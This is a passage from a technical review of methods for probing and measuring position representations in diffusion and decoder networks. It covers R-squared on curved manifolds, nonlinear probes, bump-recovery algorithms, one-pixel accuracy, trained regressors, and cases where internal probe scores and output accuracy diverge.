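- the covariance of t and sin t, which is (sin a − a cos a)/a

Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances gives

R² = 3(sin a − a cos a)² / [a⁴(1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a))]

For a half circle, a = π/2 and the formula gives 0.986. For a full circle, a = π and it simplifies to 6/π², or 0.608. Two full turns give 0.152.

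| Arc | Linear probe | Linear probe with squares and products added | Best possible probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half circle | 0.986 | 0.9997 | 1 |
| Three-quarter circle | 0.904 | 0.987 | 1 |
| Full circle | 0.608 | 0.760 | 1 |
| Two turns | 0.152 | 0.190 | 0.25 |

The half circle shows that a strongly bent manifold can still give a high R-squared. Its direction turns by 180 degrees from one end to the other, and the two ends are 36% closer in a straight line than along the arc. If the arc represents 32 pixels, the typical error is only 1.1 pixels, but the errors are systematic rather than random. The probe places both edges of the canvas 3.0 pixels too close to the centre and positions in between up to 1.2 pixels too far from it. A plot of the errors against the true position would show this pattern.

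On the full circle, R-squared is only 0.608, even though the embedding is just as orderly. Every position has its own point, except the two ends, which meet. But the linear probe predicts 23.2 for both position 20 and position 28, and it predicts the centre of the canvas for both edges. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the layer represents position imprecisely.

With two turns, however, each point on the circle corresponds to two positions half a canvas apart. No probe can distinguish them from these coordinates, so the best prediction is their midpoint, which gives an R-squared of 0.25. If the radius grew slightly, so that the second turn lay just outside the first, every position would have its own point again, but a linear probe's R-squared would stay at about 0.15.

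This can easily happen in the bump networks, because they receive position as a sinusoidal encoding, in which each sine and cosine pair traces a circle. At ω = 1, the pair goes around the circle about 5.1 times across the canvas, and a linear probe on that pair alone would have an R-squared of 0.02. Pairs with lower frequencies cover only a short arc, so a linear probe can use them much more easily.

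In the grid-walker study, one network was trained on walks around obstacles. Its held-out linear R-squared for the walker's position and elapsed time fell from 0.84 after the attention layer to 0.08 after the next layer. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* attributes such drops to a nonlinear transformation in the second layer. That is plausible, but a linear score alone cannot show whether the representation now encodes the same information nonlinearly or has lost some of it.

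### Nonlinear probes

The simplest way to handle a curved embedding is to give the regression more features. With two coordinates u and v, the researcher can add u², v² and uv and run least squares as before. As the table shows, this makes the fit nearly perfect on a half circle. The full circle is harder because the label jumps from one end of its range to the other at the point where the circle closes, and adding cubes raises R-squared to only 0.827. A small neural network or a nearest-neighbour method can get much closer to 1.

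A linear probe on a reduced embedding does well only if position changes steadily along some direction of the whole embedding. A flexible nonlinear probe, by contrast, can succeed whenever different positions have distinguishable activations, regardless of how those activations are ordered.

A nearest-neighbour probe finds the closest other image in the embedding and copies its label. With 500 random positions on the canvas, the nearest one is about 0.7 pixels away on average. If the embedding keeps the true nearest neighbours together, this probe has an R-squared of about 0.996 in each coordinate. That would hold even if UMAP had split the canvas into dozens of small pieces and placed them at random, in which case a linear probe would have an R-squared close to zero.

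Reporting both scores is therefore useful. If both are high, the positions are present and roughly in order along straight directions. If only the nonlinear score is high, the positions are present but in a bent or broken arrangement, and the researcher has to look at the embedding to find out which. If both are low on held-out images, the embedding probably lacks the position, although the dimension reduction may have removed it. Flexible probes overfit more easily, so their scores should always come from held-out images.

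### Regression along a fitted curve

Another approach measures position along the manifold. The researcher fits a smooth curve through the embedding without using the labels, finds the point on the curve nearest each image, and records that point's distance along the curve. A linear regression then predicts the label from this distance. On the half circle, this distance is proportional to t, so R-squared rises from 0.986 to 1.

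Regressing the label on distance along a fitted curve tests whether the layer keeps positions in order, which a nearest-neighbour probe does not. If the layer stored positions in a shuffled sequence, distance along the curve would predict the label poorly. Fitting the curve by joining the images in label order would invalidate the test, because such a curve could zigzag through any arrangement and still score well. The method is also less reliable where the manifold nearly touches itself, because the nearest point on the curve may be on the wrong stretch. Two coordinates require a surface instead of a curve, and a surface is harder to fit with 500 points.

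### Sine and cosine targets for periodic labels

Some labels are circular. December is next to January, but numbering the months from 1 to 12 puts them eleven steps apart. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models place both weekdays and months on circles, visible in the top two principal components at many layers. If the seven weekdays lay on a perfect circle, regressing their numbers on the two coordinates would give an R-squared of only 0.66. The R-squared expected by chance with two slopes and seven points is 0.33, so the result would look unconvincing even though the representation was perfect.

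For a label x with period T, the researcher can fit one regression to sin(2πx/T) and another to cos(2πx/T) instead of fitting x itself. Both targets are linear functions of the coordinates of a circle, so both regressions fit the weekday circle perfectly. The two predictions are the coordinates of a point whose angle gives the label, and the error should be measured the short way around the circle. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) applied a probe built from sine waves to weekdays and months. The probe decoded these labels with high accuracy in every model tested, even though holding out one weekday leaves only six for the fit.

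Sine and cosine targets would be wrong for the ordinary bump canvas, because it has edges and position 0 should not equal position 32. In the version with wrap-around positions, x and y would each need a sine and a cosine, for four regressions in total.

A periodic target can seem suitable and still not match what a layer represents. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They reduced the activations to five principal components and searched for a circle of answers. At the last word of the question, they could not reliably find one before layers 22 to 25. But transplanting part of the activations from one question to another changed the model's answer accordingly from about layer 18. The circular probe failed at that stage because its target was the month, while the model represented the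 plain sum, 8 + 6 = 14, using periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12.

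## Recovering the label from the generated image

A probe can predict the requested position perfectly even if the model draws the bump somewhere else. The output test catches such errors because it measures the position in the finished image.

### Finding the bump

In the first bump study, Liang and colleagues located the bump with standard functions from OpenCV, an image-processing library. Their algorithm has four steps.

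1. Choose a brightness threshold with Otsu's method and mark every pixel darker than that.
2. Trace the outline, or contour, of each connected group of marked pixels.
3. If there is exactly one contour, draw the smallest upright rectangle around it and return the rectangle's centre.
4. If there is no contour, or more than one, return the centroid of the whole image.

Otsu's method tries every threshold and keeps the one that best separates the pixels into a dark group and a light group. It maximises

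w₀ · w₁ · (m₀ − m₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels in the two groups and m₀ and m₁ are their average brightnesses. For a bump with σ = 1 centred on a pixel, the best split puts the 21 darkest pixels in one group. Their average brightness is 130, compared with 254 for the rest, which gives a value of 312. Marking only 13 pixels would give 305, and marking 25 would give 289. The 21 pixels form a 5 by 5 square without its corners, so the rectangle is 5 pixels wide and 5 high.

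The rectangle's edges fall on pixel boundaries, so its centre moves in steps of half a pixel. The published formula for the centre can also shift the estimate. If the marked pixels run from 14 to 18, their middle is 16, but the formula adds half the width to the first pixel and gets 14 + 5/2 = 16.5. OpenCV numbers pixels from 0, so the result could instead be 15.5, depending on how the code stores the labels. A third error occurs at the edge of the canvas. If a bump is centred on the outermost column, only three of its five dark columns are visible, so the middle of the rectangle is one pixel too far in.

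A darkness-weighted average of the pixel positions would be more precise. For a perfect bump at 16.1, it gives 16.10, but it is sensitive to the background. If the right half of the canvas were one brightness level out of 255 too dark, the estimate for a bump in the middle would move by 1.1 pixels. The average should therefore cover only a small window around the bump.

In the follow-up, Liang and colleagues used the location of the darkest pixel instead. They probably changed the method because some of their new images contained a vertical and a horizontal stripe, with the label at the crossing. A rectangle around the two stripes would cover the whole canvas, wherever they crossed. The crossing has a brightness of 0, while the stripes elsewhere are no darker than about 128, so the darkest pixel is easy to find. This method can only return whole-pixel positions, and it returns one for any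 image, even one with two bumps. Liang and colleagues keep the centroid as a fallback for such images but don't specify how the algorithm recognises them.

### Accuracy within one pixel

An image counts as correct if both recovered coordinates are less than one pixel from the requested ones. Write (μx, μy) for the request and (μ̂x, μ̂y) for the estimate. Then

accuracy = (1/500) Σ 1(|μx − μ̂x| < 1) · 1(|μy − μ̂y| < 1)

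where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the 500 generated images. The product means that an image with the right x and the wrong y scores 0. Dropping one of the two factors gives a separate accuracy for x or y.

If the recovered position were always the centre of the canvas, it would be within a pixel of the requested x for 2/32 of positions, and likewise for y. The chance level is therefore (2/32)² = 1/256, or about 0.4% (2 images in 500). For one coordinate, it is 6.25% (31 images in 500).

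If the errors in x and y are independent and normally distributed around zero, the typical error determines the accuracy:

| Typical error per coordinate, in pixels | Correct in one coordinate | Correct in both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 68% | 47% |
| 2 | 38% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 4% |

This is a much stricter standard than R-squared. A probe with an R-squared of 0.95 has a typical error of 2.1 pixels, so only about 14% of its predictions would count as correct. Still, the one-pixel tolerance is ten times the spacing of the densest training set. A model could place every bump nine training positions away from the requested one and still have an accuracy of 100%.

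The follow-up uses the same formula for its grid of positions, but its standard is probably stricter. If the requested position and the position of the darkest pixel are both whole numbers, they can differ by less than one only if they are equal. A bump 0.6 pixels off could pass in the first study but would usually fail in the follow-up, so the two studies' accuracies are not directly comparable.

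Sampling error is modest in both. With 500 images and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points.

### How the fallback hides the type of failure

Liang and colleagues saw three kinds of failure: images with no bump, images with one bump in the wrong place, and images with several bumps in the wrong places. The accuracy formula scores all of these as 0, although they suggest different problems. A model that draws one clean bump two pixels too far left has learned what the images look like and roughly how to use the label, while a model that draws nothing may have learned neither. All three kinds occur early in training, and later most failures are single misplaced bumps.

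The fallback also makes the recovered positions misleading. A brightness-weighted centroid of a mostly white image is always near the middle of the canvas. Even two bumps near the left edge would move it by only about 0.3 pixels. In a plot of recovered positions, blank images and images with several bumps would therefore look like single bumps at the centre. If the code inverts the image first, the centroid of two bumps is the point halfway between them. A request for x = 16 could then count as correct when the bumps are at 6 and 26.

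Blank images can raise the accuracy if the requested positions are close to the centre. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues left a region in the middle of the canvas, about 3.5% of the data, out of training and tested the model there. If that region is a 6 by 6 square, a model that drew only blank images would have an accuracy of (2/6)², or 11%, instead of 0.4%. The follow-up removes positions 13 to 19 and scores x and y separately. For a single coordinate in that range, blank images would be scored as correct about 30% of the time. Accuracy on a held-out region should therefore be compared with the chance level for that region.

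It would be better to assign no position to blank images and images with several bumps, and to report how many there are of each. The contour count alone can't always identify these images. Otsu's method splits the pixels into two groups even if the image contains only faint noise, so a nearly blank image can produce dozens of tiny contours. A single dark speck next to a perfect bump would also send the image to the fallback. Requiring a minimum size and darkness for each contour would fix most of these cases.

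For images with exactly one bump, the signed errors also matter. Suppose one model places every bump 1.2 pixels too far right, while another places bumps at random. The first has an accuracy of 0% and the second about 0.4%, so ranking by accuracy puts the worse model first. The first model's average signed error is +1.2 pixels in x and 0 in y, which suggests a constant shift, possibly in the measuring algorithm. The median distance is also useful because a few extreme failures barely affect it. If 90% of bumps are 0.3 pixels off and 10% are 15 pixels off, the mean error is 1.8 pixels and the median is 0.3.

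### Calibration on training images

Running the recovery algorithm on training images, whose labels are exact, would reveal any constant shift or edge error. Any error on these images comes from the algorithm, because the model did not generate them.

Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, used this kind of calibration. They trained diffusion models on simple drawings in which one feature determines another. In the first task, a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow have to obey the geometry of light. Let l₁ be the horizontal distance from the sun to the pole, h₁ the sun's height above the top of the pole, h₂ the height of the pole and l₂ the length of the shadow. The sun, the top of the pole and the end of the shadow lie on one line if

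l₁h₂ = l₂h₁

For example, if the sun is 8 pixels to the left of a 9-pixel pole and 6 pixels above its top, the shadow has to be 12 pixels long.

To measure these lengths, Han and colleagues first separated the elements by colour, using the same colour ranges they had used to draw them. They then counted the elements with contour detection and marked an image as invalid if any were missing. In the remaining images, they located key points, such as the centre of the sun and the end of the shadow, and computed the lengths from them. On training images, the measurements fit the true rule with an R-squared near 1 in all four tasks, so rounding to whole pixels can't explain a large departure from the rule in generated images.

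Their main model was unconditional, meaning that it generated drawings without receiving a label. There was no requested value to compare with the recovered one, so the test compared two quantities recovered from the same image. Each task had a coarse rule and a fine rule, and the model generated 2,000 images per task.

| Task | Coarse rule | Fine rule | Invalid images | R-squared for the fine rule | Error |
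| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides | l₁h₂ = l₂h₁ | 30.15% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Two rectangles in perspective | Left one longer | Lengths in proportion to distances | 40.45% | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Two touching circles | Different radii | One radius √2 times the other | 41.75% | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Two squares | Upper one smaller | Lower side 1.5 times the upper | 24.90% | 0.79 | 0.46 |

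Only one image in the experiment broke a coarse rule, in the first task. The fine rules held only loosely, especially for the circles. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with other architectures, larger training sets and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

R-squared doesn't fully measure how well the images follow such a rule, because a fitted line can have the wrong slope. If every lower square were exactly twice as wide as the upper one, the points would lie on a line and R-squared would be 1, although the rule requires a ratio of 1.5. The error in the last column is the sum of the deviation in slope, the deviation in intercept and a variance term. The squares have a much higher R-squared than the circles but also a slightly larger error.

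A further drawback of comparing two recovered quantities is that measurement error in the one on the horizontal axis flattens the fitted line. If such errors made up 10% of the variance in the measured upper side, a true slope of 1.5 would appear as 1.35. This cannot happen in the bump task, because the requested position is exact.

The share of invalid images is harder to interpret. Some drawings may lack an element, but others could contain it in a colour slightly outside the range the algorithm accepts. Training images have exactly the right colours, so calibrating on them would not reveal this problem. A researcher could check for it by blurring or tinting some training images and measuring them again, or by inspecting a sample of the invalid images by eye. The scores also exclude invalid images, and Han and colleagues restricted the fits to the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles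 for stability. An R-squared of 0.85 in the first task therefore describes at most 70% of the generated images.

Calibration can also help choose a tolerance. In the first task, only 10 generated images had a ratio l₂h₁/(l₁h₂) within 0.01 of the correct value. But in a 32 by 32 image, changing a 10-pixel length by one pixel changes the ratio by about 10%, so many training images might fail this test too. The share of training images within the same tolerance would be the right comparison.

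Han and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation. They analyse a simplified image in which the sizes of two patches must add up to 1, and prove that a two-layer network trained in the usual way keeps a constant error in following this rule. However, their network processes each patch separately, so neither patch's output can depend on the other. A U-Net combines information from the whole image, so the proof is less relevant to the experiments.

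They then tried to improve the model by using a classifier to steer generation towards images that follow the fine rule. R-squared rose to 0.90, 0.85, 0.67 and 0.84. The classifier was right on only 60% to 80% of test images, even though the key-point method could measure the same rule almost perfectly in training images. When a formula can compute the label from the image, it is therefore likely to measure it better than a trained network.

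### Trained regressors

Because no simple formula can recover a person's age from a photograph, researchers train a regressor, a neural network that predicts the label from the pixels. They train it on real images with known labels and then apply it to generated ones.

*Attribute2Image* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2015) is an early example of this approach. Its model generated faces from 73 attributes, such as age and expression, and a separate regression network estimated the attributes of each generated face. The regression network's mean squared error was 14.51 on real test photographs, 16.71 on faces from the best model and 17.20 on faces from a simpler one. The score on real photographs is needed to see that most of the error on generated faces could come from the regression network.

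The result is weaker than it looks for two reasons. Yan and colleagues generated ten faces for each set of attributes and scored only the best one, which favours models with a lot of random variation. If the errors were normally distributed, the best of ten would on average be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The regressor's output also depended on image sharpness. As a baseline, they scored the training photographs whose attributes were closest to the request, and the error was 21.88. Blurring the same photographs raised it to 28.24, although blurring doesn't change the person or their age.

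Later studies of continuous labels use the Label Score, which is the average absolute difference between the requested label and the regressor's estimate, so a lower score is better. *Continuous Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks (cGAN) with Generator Regularization* (2021) applies it to RC-49, a set of computer-rendered images of 49 chairs from different angles. The models generated 200 images at each of 899 angles between 0 and 90 degrees. A regressor trained on all 44,051 images in the dataset then estimated the angle in each generated image.

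At chance level, always estimating 45 degrees would give a Label Score of 22.5, and random angles would give 30. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Covariance-Aware Vicinal Latent Diffusion for Continuous Conditional Image Generation*, report 28.7 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a text-to-image model, so it apparently made almost no use of the requested angle. Several models designed for continuous labels scored close to 1 degree. They also compared two ways of strengthening the label's influence in their own model, CAViLD. The Label Score fell from 1.04 to 0.94 for chairs and from 5.50 to 3.95 for the steering angle in driving scenes, but barely changed for the ages of faces, from 5.22 to 5.20.

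A single average can hide how the recovered label changes with the requested one. *Characterizing the Features of Mitotic Figures Using a Conditional Diffusion Probabilistic Model* (2023) plots the recovered label against the requested label for images of cells, where the label is the probability that a cell is dividing. Two models each generated 1,000 series of 11 images, with requested values from 0 to 1 and the same random seed throughout a series. A trained classifier then scored the images. The median score rose steeply from a requested value of 0.6 for the model trained only on the labels 0 and 1, and more gradually for the model also trained on intermediate labels. The difference suggests that the first model had not learned the values in between, but a classifier's scores can also jump from low to high when the images change gradually. Scoring real cells with intermediate labels would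 show how much of the jump comes from the classifier.

Regressors also tend to pull their estimates towards the average label. For a least-squares regression, the average estimate changes by R-squared times the change in the true label. With an R-squared of 0.9, the average estimate for bumps at x = 32 would be 30.4, so even perfect images would fail the one-pixel test. A plot of estimated against true labels for held-out real images would show this shrinkage, and the researcher could correct for it.

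### Independence from the probe

The algorithm recovers a bump's position from the pixels, without using the activations, UMAP or a fitted regression. An embedding that creates false order can therefore raise the probe's R-squared but not the accuracy measured from the images. The algorithm uses the formula for the images, so it needs no training data, which could contain mistakes.

The two scores are less statistically independent when they come from the same samples. In the first bump study, the activations for the probe and the pixels used to measure accuracy came from the same 500 generated images. If the random draw included many difficult positions, both scores could fall. Using separate draws of images for the two tests would remove this connection with little extra work.

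Trained regressors can share errors with the model they are supposed to check. Suppose a dataset of faces lists everyone over 50 as five years younger than they are. A model trained on it would generate a face that looks 60 when given the label 55, and a regressor trained on the same data would estimate 55. The image would score very well even though the face looks five years too old. A subtler problem arises if the model copies training images that were also used to train the regressor, because the regressor is probably more accurate on those than on new ones. In the RC-49 study, the regressor's training set included every image available to the generator. The labels came from the rendering software, so wrong labels were not a concern, but copying still could be.

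The scoring regressor is even less independent of the generative model if a regressor also helps to train that model. CAViLD first compresses images into a smaller representation, and at this stage it uses a fixed regressor to penalise reconstructions whose estimated label is too far from the true one. If the scoring regressor was trained on similar data, a good Label Score may partly reflect this penalty. This affects the comparison between CAViLD's two methods less, provided that both use the same compression stage.

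Tang, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *ScoreDial*, show that a regressor's score can be badly misleading when the same regressor steers generation. They trained regressors on human ratings of tyre treads, rooms, food and soap. Their system, ScoreDial, repeatedly adjusts each image during generation to bring the regressor's score closer to the requested value. They compared it with MPGD-flow, an adaptation of an earlier steering method. For the apparent slip resistance of tyres, rated from 0 to 1, the average error according to the steering regressor was 0.003 for MPGD-flow and 0.013 for ScoreDial.

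Tang and colleagues got very different results from a second regressor, which they fitted to the same ratings but based on a different pretrained network and never used for steering. When the requested slip resistance rose from 0.1 to 0.9, this regressor's score rose by 0.285 for ScoreDial and fell by 0.021 for MPGD-flow. Human raters, who saw rows of images from both systems, chose ScoreDial's row as the clearer progression 95% of the time. MPGD-flow had apparently changed the pixels in ways that moved the steering regressor's score toward the requested value without making the tyres look any more slip-resistant.

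Part of the gap between the requested change of 0.8 and the measured rise of 0.285 is probably shrinkage. The second regressors had cross-validated R-squared values of at least 0.61. At 0.61, even perfect images would raise the score by only about 0.49. Tang and colleagues therefore compared the systems' changes with each other instead of treating the second regressor's scores as exact values. Both regressors also learned from the same ratings, so they could share any bias in them. As a check, 15 new raters scored ScoreDial's images without knowing the requested values. Their average ratings followed the requests with an R-squared of 0.67 for tyres and 0.79 for the translucency of soap.

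## How the internal and output measures agree and disagree

In the first bump study, the probe's R-squared and the accuracy of the images rose together during training. Liang and colleagues concluded that a good internal representation is the key to accurate images. In later experiments, however, some networks generated wrong images even though a probe could read the right position from their activations, and one network generated a perfect image even though its internal representation was disorderly.

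### Three phases of training

Liang and colleagues varied the spacing d from 0.1 to 1.0 and kept σ at 1.0. They computed both scores every 6,400 steps over the 320,000 steps of training. They saw three phases in every model:

- **Phase A:** The embedding of layer 4 has no particular structure. Some images are blank, some contain several bumps in the wrong places, and some contain a single misplaced bump.
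- **Phase B:** The embedding is a two-dimensional surface, or nearly so, but the positions on it are out of order. Most failures are now single misplaced bumps, and the bumps gradually get closer to the requested positions.
- **Phase C:** The surface is in order and the bumps are in the right places.

One map shows accuracy and another shows average R-squared, both with spacing on one axis and training steps on the other. The maps look much alike, and in both, models with denser training data generally reach high scores sooner.

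The model trained at d = 0.1 became accurate before the model trained at d = 1.0, which is evidence against pure memorisation. The training set has 102,400 images at d = 0.1 but only 1,024 at d = 1.0, so after the same number of steps the second model has seen each of its images 100 times as often. Both models were tested only on positions from their own training sets, so if they had stored every position as a separate case, the model with 1,024 cases should have become accurate first. Seeing many different positions seems to have helped more than seeing the same ones repeatedly. With enough training, the models with sparse data could also become accurate.

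The disorder in phase B could be in the representation itself, or it could arise because the regression uses the requested position while the activations come from generating an image that may show the bump elsewhere. Suppose the request is x = 10 and the model draws the bump at x = 22. If layer 4 represents what the network is drawing, this image's point will lie among the other points for 22 but have the label 10. Even a perfectly ordered map of the drawn positions would then look scrambled and have a low R-squared. A misplaced bump would lower both scores, so part of the match between the two maps could be automatic.

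A second regression to predict the recovered position would help distinguish these explanations. If R-squared were high for the recovered position but low for the requested one, the layer would already represent the positions in order, but the network would still have to learn which position each label specifies.

### Unequal spacing in x and y

Liang and colleagues also used unequal spacing to test whether the networks learn x and y separately. One training set had a spacing of 0.1 in x and 1.0 in y, and another had 0.1 and 0.5. Because denser data had led to faster learning, they expected a network with a factorized representation to learn x and y at different rates.

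In both cases, the R-squared curves for x and y moved together, which Liang and colleagues took as a possible sign that the representation is coupled rather than factorized. Accuracy was generally higher for y, the coordinate with fewer values, and overall performance was worse than with equal spacing.

The higher accuracy for y is less surprising given how many images there are of each value. The first of these training sets has 320 values of x and 32 values of y, or 10,240 images, so each value of x appears in 32 images and each value of y in 320. Because the network is trained on more values of x but ten times as many examples of each value of y, it isn't obvious which coordinate it should learn first.

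The matching R-squared curves are also weak evidence of a coupled representation. Both regressions use the same UMAP embedding of the same images, so a tear in the embedding could lower both scores. Both coordinates also depend on the network first learning to draw a single bump. For either reason, the scores could rise together even if the network encoded x and y separately. A more direct test would examine whether changes in x and y move the activations in independent directions.

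### Why the agreement is hard to interpret

Accuracy and R-squared both tend to rise with training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.9 with the number of training steps, and they have a correlation of 0.85 with each other. The correlation that remains after allowing for training steps is

(0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9)/(1 − 0.9²) = 0.21

which is much less impressive. These numbers are made up, but the same calculation on the real scores would be easy.

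Comparing runs that differ only in their random seed would be even better. The maps that Liang and colleagues published show only the best of three seeds, so they leave out most of this variation. The discarded runs could be informative because some seeds never formed a meaningful manifold. If those runs also generated worse images than the successful runs after the same number of training steps, training time could not explain the difference.

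Such a comparison still wouldn't show that the ordered manifold causes the accurate images. Better training could improve both independently, or the activations in layer 4 could be ordered because other parts of the network had already determined where the bump should go.

### Correct positions inside and wrong images outside

The clearest disagreement comes from the 2025 study in which Liang and colleagues gave networks x and y as separate inputs and held back a block of combinations from training. Every value of x and y still appeared in the training data as part of other combinations. The networks are decoders that turn a position into a 28 by 28 image in a single pass, without denoising. In one version, each coordinate is a list of 28 numbers with a small peak at the requested value, and in another it is a single number.

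For requests inside the block, the networks generally drew several bumps. The version with peaked inputs did somewhat better near the edge of the block, where the requested bump overlaps with bumps from the training data. Yet the R-squared of a linear probe for x and y, fitted at each layer, declined only gradually with depth.

Liang and colleagues found that the wrong images follow a simple rule. Let D(x, y) be the network's output, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the input codes in the training data. For an unseen combination,

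D(x, y) ≈ D(x, ȳ) + D(x̄, y)

The first term is roughly what the network draws for this x when y could be anything, and the second is roughly what it draws for this y when x could be anything. The network adds the two, but the task requires a bump only where they cross.

They describe the same failure with a measure of similarity between requests. Let κx be 1 if two requests have the same x and 0 otherwise, and define κy in the same way. The similarity is then

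κx + κy − κxκy

Two requests count as similar (a value of 1) if they share x, y or both. For example, (14, 14) is similar to (14, 3) but not to (5, 3). The measured overlap between generated images resembled this pattern. If the network had combined the coordinates properly, only requests that matched in both x and y would have produced the same bump.

An idealised example shows why a probe can miss this failure. Suppose the request is (12, 16), and the network draws four bumps, each a quarter as dark as normal, at (12, 3), (12, 25), (3, 16) and (25, 16). The darkness-weighted average position is (13, 15), one pixel off in each coordinate. If the outer bumps stay at coordinates 3 and 25, the average x-position is always x/2 + 7, where x is the requested x-position. If the missing block is 8 pixels wide and centred on the canvas, the error is at most 2 pixels. A linear probe on the pixels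 can compute this average. If the probe were perfect everywhere outside the block, its R-squared over the whole canvas would be about 0.998, although every image inside the block was wrong.

The effect also occurs with a single coordinate. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a network on one handwritten digit 4, rotated to all angles except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, the network mostly produced a blend of the images at 160 and 200 degrees, but the UMAP embeddings of its layers stayed smooth. This makes sense because a gradual blend between two images follows a straight line in pixel space. The blends are ordered by angle along that line, so a linear probe could read the angle from them even though none of them shows a properly rotated digit.

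### The volume and factorization metrics

To find out what happens inside the missing block, Liang and colleagues measured how a layer's activations respond to small changes in the label. Let a be the change in the activations per pixel of movement in x, and b the change per pixel of movement in y. The two vectors are the columns of the Jacobian matrix J, and multiplying its transpose by J gives

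g = JᵀJ

This 2 by 2 matrix contains the squared length of a, written gxx, the squared length of b, written gyy, and their dot product gxy, which appears twice. The volume metric is

dv = √(gxx · gyy − gxy²)

It measures how large an area of the latent manifold corresponds to one square pixel of the canvas. If it is large at one position and small at another, the layer stretches some parts of the canvas and squeezes others. The factorization metric is

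1 − |gxy|/(gxx + gyy)

It equals 1 when x and y move the activations at right angles to each other.

For example, suppose a layer has two outputs. If a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 2), the volume is 6 and the factorization score is 1. If b = (1, 2) instead, the volume is still 6 but the factorization score falls to 0.79, so the two metrics measure different kinds of distortion.

The factorization score can never be lower than 0.5, which is its value when a and b are identical. It can also be high when both coordinates change the output in the same direction, if one has a much stronger effect than the other. With a = (10, 0) and b = (1, 0), both coordinates change the same output, yet the score is 0.90. Dividing |gxy| by √(gxx · gyy) would fix this, because the result is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the directions.

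In the convolutional decoders, the volume became more uneven from layer to layer, especially in the missing block. The factorization score, like the probe's R-squared, declined fairly gently in most cases. It dropped more sharply in shallow networks with two input numbers, probably because they have only a few layers to expand those numbers into 784 pixels.

In volume maps, unevenness within a layer is more informative than absolute values or the direction of the distortion. Absolute values from different layers aren't comparable, because multiplying all the activations by 10 multiplies the volume by 100 without changing the information. The direction isn't a reliable warning sign, because fully connected networks seemed to distort the missing block in the opposite way from convolutional ones.

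Liang and colleagues then tested whether the distortion and the failure would disappear together by adding training images of single vertical or horizontal stripes, which each show one coordinate without the other. A network trained only on stripes drew crossed stripes at the right place for unseen combinations of coordinates, and adding some bump images to the training turned the crossings into proper bumps. In a network trained on both stripes and bumps, the volume stayed relatively smooth and uniform, even in the missing block.

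The stripes also greatly reduced the number of images needed for 90% accuracy. With bumps alone, that number grew roughly as the cube of the image width, but with stripes it grew in proportion to the width.

A second method needed no extra images. The network first turned each value of x and each value of y into its own two-dimensional grid, and training penalised complicated grids. Without the penalty, the network had the lowest error on familiar combinations and the highest on unseen ones. With the full penalty, it did best on unseen combinations and still had low error on familiar ones. In both methods, the network lays out each coordinate on the image grid before combining the two, a step Liang and colleagues consider essential.

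In these experiments, the volume metric was a better guide to failure than the probe, partly because it describes each position separately, whereas R-squared summarises the whole canvas. But the comparison between maps was largely visual, so there is no threshold above which a network can be expected to fail.

### A correct image from a disorderly network

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that generate identical-looking pictures of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and outputs its colour, so running it for every pixel produces the picture. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The second had the same architecture but started from random weights and learned to copy the first network's picture through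 conventional gradient-based training.

The networks are very different inside. Since the input is a pixel's position, each neuron's activity across all inputs also forms an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons' images are irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the skull become symmetric only at the output.

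Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as the shape shared by both halves, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because changing one feature also changes others that should be independent of it.

The test was to vary one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink while the rest stayed intact. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways. The published examples were chosen to show both networks at their best, but the full set of results is available.

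Individual neurons may be the wrong units to examine, because an orderly representation could look chaotic if its directions were spread over many neurons. Rotating the activations would then reveal the order. Kumar and colleagues looked at the principal components and also changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of units. The trained copy still looked disorderly, while the Picbreeder network still produced meaningful variations.

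This is strong evidence that a network can produce a perfect output without an orderly internal representation, but it isn't quite a case of low R-squared. Both networks receive the coordinates as inputs, so a linear probe could probably recover them from the early layers of either one. The trained copy doesn't reuse the same computation for both halves of the skull, but a position probe doesn't measure that. It also learned just one picture, and nothing in its training rewarded a representation that would help with others. An orderly representation would be much more useful in a model that has to draw a bump in 102,400 places.

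In a simpler example, many of the bump models drew accurate images despite a weak signal at the bottleneck. A low score at one layer therefore gives little information about the network as a whole.

### Abilities that appear before prompts work

A network may also be able to draw something before the usual input produces it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles. They asked the models for small blue circles, which were missing from the training data, and used a separate classifier to measure the size and colour of the generated circles.

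With the normal input, some of the five runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. Park and colleagues tried two other ways to get small blue circles from the same models. In the first, they added or subtracted the component for a concept, such as blue, in the network's internal representation of the input. In the second, they exaggerated the requested colour, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods worked consistently in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

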